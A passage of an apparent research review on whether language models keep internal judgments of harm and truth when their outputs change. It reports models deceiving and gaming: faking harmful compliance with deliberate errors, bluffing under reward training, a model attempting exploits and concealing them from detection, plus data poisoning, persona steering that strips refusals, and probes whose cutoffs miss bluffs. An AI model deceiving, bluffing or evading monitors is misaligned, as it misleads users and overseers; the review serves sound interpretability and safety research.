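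| Model | Conversation | Tools visible, reply in prose | Told to use the tool | Harmfulness AUROC with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 78.7 | 53.7 | 0.896 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 81.1 | 29.5 | 0.913 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 55.1 | 9.6 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 71.5 | 60.7 | 0.894 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 64.2 | 45.4 | 0.867 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 0.825 |
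| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 85.7 | 67.3 | 0.879 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8 | 88.9 | 79.4 | 0.758 |

Refusals fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Part of the drop appeared when the model could see the tools, even though the prompt asked for an ordinary reply. Describing the model as an agent without showing it any tools made little consistent difference. Some of the gap could come from the scoring, because Rodríguez and colleagues scored one setting by looking for tool calls and the other by using another model as a judge.

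The harmfulness signal transferred much better than the refusals did. But the researchers measured it just before the answer, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations track whether the model refuses. The harmfulness and refusal directions were closely aligned where Rodríguez and colleagues could measure both. The models also refused nearly all the harmful requests in conversation, so a direction fitted on conversations could have captured refusal instead of harmfulness.

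The result for Llama-3.1-8B makes this unlikely to be the full explanation. Suppose the direction detected only actual refusals, and the model refused no harmless requests. With tools, the model refused 9.6% of the harmful requests. Those would rank above every harmless request, and the other harmful requests would tie with the harmless ones, giving an AUROC of 0.096 + 0.904/2, or about 0.55. The measured value was 0.81, so the direction also partly separated the harmful requests that the model accepted from the harmless ones. That could reflect a judgment of harm, or an inclination to refuse that was too weak to produce a refusal.

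Rodríguez and colleagues argue that tools raise the level of harm at which a model refuses. Among requests with similar harmfulness readings, models refused fewer when they had tools. The gap was widest in the third of requests with the lowest readings, where it ranged from 43 to 98 percentage points. This comparison assumes that a given reading means the same thing in both settings, which may not hold because tools shifted the activations as a whole, including along the harmfulness direction. The AUROC within each setting is safer evidence because a uniform shift doesn't affect it.

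The models also seem to compute harmfulness somewhat differently when they have tools. In the seven models other than GPT-OSS, the researchers identified the neurons that contributed most to the signal in each setting. Disabling the neurons identified for one setting weakened the signal there more than disabling those identified for the other. Information about harm therefore carries over between settings, but the internal judgment may not be exactly the same.

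### A false answer in place of a refusal

A model that judges a request harmful can also pretend to comply. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025) studies responses that look harmful but are deliberately wrong. In one example, a model works through an arithmetic problem with a criminal theme. It reaches the correct answer, 18, in its written reasoning, then describes the subject as harmful, deliberately introduces an error and gives the answer as 20. The researchers had edited this reasoning to remove references to the model's instructions.

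Both separations may occur in this one response. The model treats the request as harmful but doesn't refuse, and it works out the right answer but reports another. The judgment of harm still affects the output, because it leads the model to lie. A drop in refusals therefore doesn't show that this judgment has stopped affecting what the model says, and it may not even show that the model has become more useful to someone with bad intentions.

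Panfilov and colleagues gave more than 80 models an explicit choice between refusing, complying and faking. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B faked 19.4% of its responses and refused in 79.8%, while GPT-5 almost never faked. Among nine models also tested on MASK, those that lied more under pressure were no more likely to fake. More capable models produced more convincing fakes when told to, and these fooled every automated judge the researchers tried.

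Linear probes did better, flagging more than 99% of the faked responses and fewer than 5% of ordinary responses to harmless requests in three models with 32 billion parameters. Those two groups differ in topic as well as honesty, so this comparison alone can't show what the probes detect.

A more careful test used arithmetic problems. The researchers kept only problems that a model could solve in a harmless version, then gave it the criminal version with instructions to answer harmful questions deceptively. QwQ-32B answered 85 correctly and 85 incorrectly, and the probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.96. Both groups had the same topic and instruction, so the probe wasn't just detecting either of those. The researchers chose the probe's layer using the same problems, which probably inflates the score a little. In the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, the AUROC was only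 0.63.

The probe almost certainly detects an intention to deceive rather than a belief about the answer. Its training data paired identical true facts with instructions to be honest or dishonest, so it could not have learned to distinguish true from false. Panfilov and colleagues also averaged its score over the model's written reasoning, where the model often states its plan. GPT-5 matched the probe on QwQ-32B just by reading the text. Panfilov and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-32B to deceive. It sometimes planned a false answer and then gave the correct one, and the probe flagged those responses too.

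Steering QwQ-32B against this direction cut wrong answers on the arithmetic problems to 5%, and steering toward it raised them to 96%. The model could hardly have guessed so many correct answers, so it must still have been able to solve the problems. But the researchers also steered it throughout its reasoning, which may have prevented the decision to deceive. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about a separate step between a belief and a false report.

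### Evidence from frontier models

The findings below from Anthropic's Claude models are closely related to this question, but none of them tests whether a model's judgment stays the same when its report changes.

Anthropic publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) includes internal investigations of deception by omission and a section titled "Internal conflation of roleplay with deception". The card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) covers deception and sycophancy tests in which researchers suppressed the model's internal recognition that it was being evaluated. The card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) covers large-scale monitoring of activations and the representations behind destructive actions. According to TechRadar, Anthropic found internal signals of "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" in Mythos Preview, which had attempted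 exploits and designed a cleanup to avoid detection. These signals accompany deceptive behavior, so they are closer to a sign of intent than to a preserved belief.

The most relevant work is by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They developed a method called the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation disposes a model to say, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, it uses the average

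$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

which measures how a small change at position $t$ affects the final layer at that position and every later one $t'$. The average covers a thousand ordinary texts, so it should reflect what an activation generally leads the model to say, beyond its use in the current prompt. This makes the lens a promising way to look for a true answer that a model isn't giving.

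After chat training, the lens shows words for safety concerns while the model is still reading the user's message, which fits the finding that models encode harmfulness before the answer begins. When the researchers wrote the start of a response that went against the model's preferences, the lens showed "BUT". This may reflect an objection that the output didn't express, or the model may have been about to change course in its next sentence. Researchers could apply this to honesty by making a model state a falsehood and checking whether the lens still shows the correct answer.

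## Whether the judgment survives training and role-play

Most of the experiments so far changed a model's output for a single conversation, with a prompt or an edit to its activations. The weights stayed the same, so the model kept what it had learned. Training changes the weights, so it could change the judgment as well as the output. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned models still encoded requests as harmful after they stopped refusing, and Pandey's training against sycophancy barely affected how well probes separated true claims from false ones. But little in either kind of training would have favored losing the judgment.

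### Rewarding a model for bluffing

If a model says that a program has a bug and supplies an input that triggers it, a test can confirm the claim, but tests can't confirm that a program has no bugs. A developer who rewards both answers may therefore reward the model for calling faulty code correct. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied when a reward like this teaches a model to bluff.

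They mostly used logic puzzles, which they could generate at will and check exactly. Each puzzle has facts, rules and a goal. Suppose the facts are p1 and p2, and the rules say that p1 and p2 together give p3, and that p3 gives p4. Then the goal p4 is derivable. If the last rule requires p6 instead of p3, p4 is no longer derivable. The model answers "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow from the facts.

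The reward pays 1 for a valid proof, but it also pays a smaller amount, $b$, for "derivable" without one. A valid refutation pays $r$, and an invalid one pays nothing. When the goal is underivable, bluffing therefore earns $b$ for certain, while an honest attempt earns $r$ with probability $p$, the model's success rate at refutations. Honesty should survive if

$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

The main model, a version of Qwen2.5-3B fine-tuned on these puzzles, produced valid refutations 77% of the time before the reward training. If a bluff earns a reward of 0.6, a valid refutation would have to earn more than about 0.78 for attempting one to be better on average.

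Bottman and Oblomkov tested this condition on logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. Honesty counts as collapsed if the model gives the honest answer at most 20% of the time. It never collapsed in runs that started above the threshold. It also did not collapse in some runs that started just below the threshold, because the model got better at refutations before it stopped attempting them.

### A probe fitted before the training

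Before the reward training, the researchers fitted a linear probe to separate derivable goals from underivable ones, using activations at the last token of the prompt. The probe was 99% accurate at layer 27, which they chose for the analysis. They then applied it to the trained models without refitting it. Refitting could have hidden a change in the probe's direction. Bottman and Oblomkov cite Nabi (2026), in which similar training rotated a probe's direction while a refitted probe stayed just as accurate.

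The table shows some of the runs. In the runs with random rewards, which served as a control, each refutation received $r$ with probability equal to the model's original success rate, whether or not it was valid.

| Starting ratio $pr/b$ | Pay for refutations | Honest on underivable goals | Frozen probe's accuracy | Frozen probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Checked | 0% | 50.8% | 0.916 |
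| 0.80 | Checked | 0% | 54.2% | 0.966 |
| 0.95 | Random | 1% | 72.5% | 0.987 |
| 0.93 | Checked | 35% | 87.1% | 0.999 |
| 0.95 | Checked | 85% | 95.0% | 0.999 |
| 1.25 | Checked | 96% | 98.3% | 1.000 |

Across the ten collapsed runs from this model, the probe's AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99, so it still ranked nearly all the goals correctly. But with its old cutoff, it misclassified 55 to 98% of underivable goals as derivable. In the runs where the model stayed honest, underivable goals scored between −9 and −18 on average. In the collapsed runs, they averaged between +2 and +13, on the "derivable" side but below the +22 to +27 for goals that really were derivable. On puzzles with longer proofs, the probe was only 90% accurate to begin with, and its AUROC in six collapsed runs was between 0.90 and 0.95.

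Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the collapsed model still represents the truth but no longer reports it. The evidence is stronger than in many of the lying experiments, because these models answered "derivable" to almost everything. A signal that recorded only the final answer would have been nearly the same for every goal, so it couldn't have produced these rankings.

As in Tiwari and colleagues' test, though, a graded leaning toward one answer could have produced this result. The original model almost always answered these puzzles honestly, so the data used to fit the probe hardly distinguished the truth from the model's answer. The shift in the scores suggests that the probe partly tracks the answer the model is about to give.

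The third row of the table is evidence that the probe picks up more than that. Half the goals were derivable. Even if the probe classified all of those correctly, its overall accuracy of 72.5% means it also got about 45% of the underivable ones right, although the model answered honestly on only 1% of them. Comparing goals on which the model was equally likely to answer "derivable" would be a cleaner test.

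Working out whether a proof existed also remained useful during training, because a valid proof still received a higher reward than an unproved claim. The model might not have kept the distinction if training had made this information useless.

The result is less encouraging for monitoring than the AUROC suggests, because a monitor that kept the original cutoff would have missed more than half of the bluffs in every collapsed run. Someone would have had to notice the shift and move the cutoff, which requires labeled examples from the trained model.

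After training, probes for deception in general may work less well than a probe for one task. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) also studied models after reward training, in their case on code. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, a code-specific probe refitted on the trained model could still separate code that cheated from honest code, while refitted probes for general deception did much worse. The training may have damaged a general deception signal, or the model may never have represented gaming a test as deceiving anyone, leaving the general probes no such signal to detect.

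### Fine-tuning on wrong answers

The bluffing models learned to give false answers because those answers earned rewards. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained models on false answers directly, using five models of 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. One copy of each model learned correct answers to questions from TruthfulQA, and another learned plausible wrong ones. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter.

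Zolfaghari then fitted probes to separate the honest condition from the dishonest one. On the original models, the best probes had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.84. After the fine-tuning, they reached at least 0.9997 in all five models, and in four of them they reached that level within the first three layers. Training the models to be dishonest seems to have sharpened their representation of honesty.

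But after fine-tuning, the honest and dishonest activations came from different copies of the model, so the probes could have used any difference between the two adapters to separate them. To check this, Zolfaghari trained two more adapters on data unrelated to honesty. Probes separated them about equally well, with AUROCs between 0.99 and 1.00 from the first layer onward. In Llama-3.1-8B, the honesty probe was also perfect at the first layer, where the model is unlikely to have computed whether an answer is true.

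Zolfaghari argues that the adapters' trace is largely distinct from the honesty signal, since the two directions had average cosines below 0.05. I don't find this convincing, because the trace came from the unrelated pair of adapters. The honest and dishonest adapters would leave their own trace, which may point in a different direction. The low cosine is therefore little evidence of how much of the honesty signal consists of that trace.

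The honesty probes also worked almost perfectly on exam questions in four of the five models. An adapter's trace would explain this, because it should appear whatever the model is reading. But rewording the original questions cut the AUROC to between 0.52 and 0.59, which a trace doesn't explain. Zolfaghari notes that the adapters in that test may have had different settings from the main ones, which could partly explain the drop. Still, a judgment about whether an answer is true shouldn't depend on how the question is worded, so the drop counts against the honesty interpretation too.

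Steering along the direction was inconclusive, because steering strongly enough to change the answers tended to make the text repetitive. Zolfaghari doesn't claim that the dishonest models still encode the right answers. One could test this by fitting a truth probe on the original model and applying it unchanged to the dishonest copy, much as Bottman and Oblomkov did after reward training.

Even a sound probe that is more accurate than the model's answers doesn't show that the model is hiding anything. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu et al., 2023) sorted disagreements between probes and answers into confabulation, deception and heterogeneity, and found few cases of deception. Often the model was unsure of the answer and the probe handled the uncertainty better. In other cases the probe and the model's answers were each more accurate on different questions. The bluffing models are a better candidate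 for a gap between belief and report, because they gave the right answers until other answers brought more reward.

### Training on false facts

A developer who updates a model on new text may accidentally include misinformation. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) simulated this by continuing the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models on texts about 52 well-known facts. Some of the texts stated a fact incorrectly, such as by naming Marseille as the capital of France.

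When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27 to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more, they gave it over 55% of the time. The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models mostly switched from the true answer to the false one instead of becoming less certain.

To see where in the network this happened, Churina and colleagues used the logit lens on the 3-billion-parameter model. At each layer $\ell$ they compared the scores of the correct and incorrect answers:

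$$\Delta_\ell = \text{logit}_\ell(\text{correct}) - \text{logit}_\ell(\text{incorrect})$$

When all the texts were false, the average difference was close to zero in the middle layers and fell to −7.3 at the last layer. For the question of which animal runs fastest, "cheetah" stayed ahead of "tiger" until late in the network but ended 11.5 behind.

The researchers give two interpretations of this that are hard to reconcile. In most of the paper, they say that the false facts overwrote the model's knowledge. But when they discuss the cheetah example, they suggest that the model retrieves the right answer and then loses it in the last layers. If so, the judgment would be intact and only the output stage would have changed.

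The logit lens can't distinguish between these readings. In the middle layers, the average activation didn't favor either answer much, even at an early checkpoint, before the false texts had much effect. A value near zero after training is therefore not evidence that the correct answer survived in those layers. And if the lens detects a preference only in the last layers, any change of answer will look like a late collapse.

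Individual questions are more informative, but their results conflict. The cheetah case is consistent with the judgment being preserved. On a question about zebras, however, the false answer "okapi" had become the leading answer by layer 9.

Copying activations from a clean model into the poisoned one restored the preference for the right answer in up to 56.8% of cases. However, as in the lying experiments, the copied activations could have contained the answer itself.

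Some signs suggest that more than the output changed. When Churina and colleagues asked a poisoned model to explain why helium has atomic number 4, its explanation gave helium four protons instead of two. But their prompt included the false answer, so the model may have generated a reason to fit it.

The models also gave fewer correct answers in Russian, although the misinformation was in English. If the training had changed only what the models say in English, their Russian answers should have stayed as accurate as before. But longer training also made them repeat themselves and write fragments, which could explain some of the decline. In Russian they gave unclear answers more often and the false answer less consistently.

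This study shows that training can replace a fact in a model's answers, and suggests, but doesn't prove, that it can replace the model's judgment too. Keeping track of the truth helped the bluffing models but not these, so it would be less surprising if these models lost track of it.

### Playing a character and becoming one

A model playing Aristotle may say that the Sun goes around the Earth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether playing a character also changes what a model internally treats as true. The tests used ten historical figures and five generic characters from past eras, mainly with Llama-3.3-70B.

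For each character, the test used false statements that the character would have believed and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. A truth probe scored each statement on a scale where 0 is the average for ordinary false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. If the model took on the character's beliefs, scores for the false statements that the character would have believed should move toward 1.

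The characters were induced with a prompt, a list of biographical facts, or fine-tuning on 300 answers in character. All three methods changed what the model said but had little effect on the probe's scores. After fine-tuning, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the probe's score for the character's errors moved only 0.05 toward the true end.

Two more intensive kinds of training had larger effects. Open Character Training teaches a model a written description of a character's outlook, then trains it on reflections in that character's voice. The other trains a model on a narrow set of harmful answers, here bad medical advice, and produces emergent misalignment, meaning the model becomes harmful much more generally. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B.

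| Training | Shift toward "true" on the probe | Defends the false claim when challenged | Reasons from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row covers different statements from the other two. Its probe figure comes from claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse their perpetrators, while its behavioral figures cover a wider set. Sturgeon and colleagues also report the +0.12 elsewhere as a difference between the two kinds of false statement, so it may not be directly comparable with the others. The order of the three seems fairly reliable, since it was the same on a smaller Qwen model, but I wouldn't read much into the exact ratios.

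The behavioral tests matter because they don't depend on the probe. A model that had only learned to recite Darwin's errors should drop them when someone objects, and the lightly trained models usually did, often while staying in character. They weren't giving in to every challenge, because they defended 65% of the claims that were both true and part of the character's beliefs. A statement's probe score also weakly predicted whether the model would defend it (correlation 0.21).

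The heavier training also rotated the truth direction. Its cosine similarity with the original direction was about 0.58 after the training that produced misalignment and averaged 0.40 after Open Character Training. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore refitted the probe on each fine-tuned model, which could create an apparent shift where there was none. They report that the original probe showed an equal or larger shift for the misaligned models. For Open Character Training, the original probe confirmed that the character's errors moved toward "true", but did not confirm that modern facts the character would have rejected moved toward "false". The evidence for that second change comes from the refitted probe and from the models' behavior, as they denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

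Ordinary role-play therefore looks much like instructed lying, because the report changes while most of the judgment stays. Heavier training can also move the judgment, though even the largest shift covered only a little over a quarter of the distance between false and true. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may also respond to how plausible or familiar a statement sounds. That would matter most here, because errors that educated people once believed tend to sound plausible.

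### Personas that stop a model refusing

A persona can also affect refusal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a direction for a compliant persona by comparing activations when a model was told to be compliant and when it was told the opposite. Adding this direction at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B cut refusals of harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

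The Llama figure overstates how compliant the model became, because part of the effect came from damaging the model. Only 42% of its responses complied with the request, and 56% were incoherent or otherwise degenerate.

Zhong and Li argue that the persona acts after the model has computed its refusal, at the stage where the refusal would reach the output. When they added the refusal direction at layer 14, before the persona, Llama refused only 2.6% of requests. Adding it at layers 22 and 24, after the persona, brought refusals back to 65.5%. These results support their account reasonably well.

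They put most weight on a different test, in which they removed the persona direction. Removing it at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction had no effect. But they had also added the persona vector at layer 20, so this mostly undid their own intervention. Removing the direction at layer 18 had no effect, as expected, because the vector hadn't been added yet. Removing it at layer 22 restored refusals to 85.9%, which is more informative, although later layers also carry the added vector forward.

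They also argue that the persona doesn't simply cancel the refusal signal, because the two directions had a cosine of only −0.18 in Llama. But the added vector was three times a reference length, so it pushed against refusal by about 0.54 reference lengths. Without knowing how strong the refusal signal was, one can't rule out that this canceled a good part of it.

Zhong and Li didn't measure whether the model still encoded the requests as harmful. Their intervention can't have changed how the layers before layer 20 processed the requests, so any harmfulness judgment formed there must have survived. We don't know whether it also survived in the later layers. In Chua and colleagues' analysis of persona attacks, the refusal signal fell but the harmfulness signal stayed, which suggests that it might have.

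### Training the output to follow the judgment

If the judgment often survives when the output changes, a developer could try to train the output to follow it. In *HARC*, Chua and colleagues train a model to tie its refusals to its harmfulness signal. Judging by their analysis of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, this should help most against personas, which leave a harmfulness signal in place, and do little when someone disguises a request as code, which suppresses both the harmfulness and refusal signals. It might even backfire against iterative rewording, where the refusal signal stayed active but the harmfulness signal did not.

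None of the honesty experiments described so far trains a model to match its reports to an internal truth signal. The closest work may be by Fel and colleagues (2026), which uses a probe's score during training. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, a probe fitted beforehand stayed largely reliable as long as the training couldn't adjust the model directly through the probe. In principle, a developer could reward a model when its answer agrees with a frozen truth probe.

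This might teach the model to change the probe's reading instead of its answer. In the bluffing experiments, the readings moved past the cutoff even though nobody was training on the probe.

Honesty is also harder to specify than refusal. A developer may want a model to refuse almost any request it judges seriously harmful, but not to avoid every statement it judges false, because then it couldn't write fiction or play Aristotle. The model's statements would have to match its judgment only when it is speaking for itself, so training would need a signal for when it is doing that, as well as one for truth.
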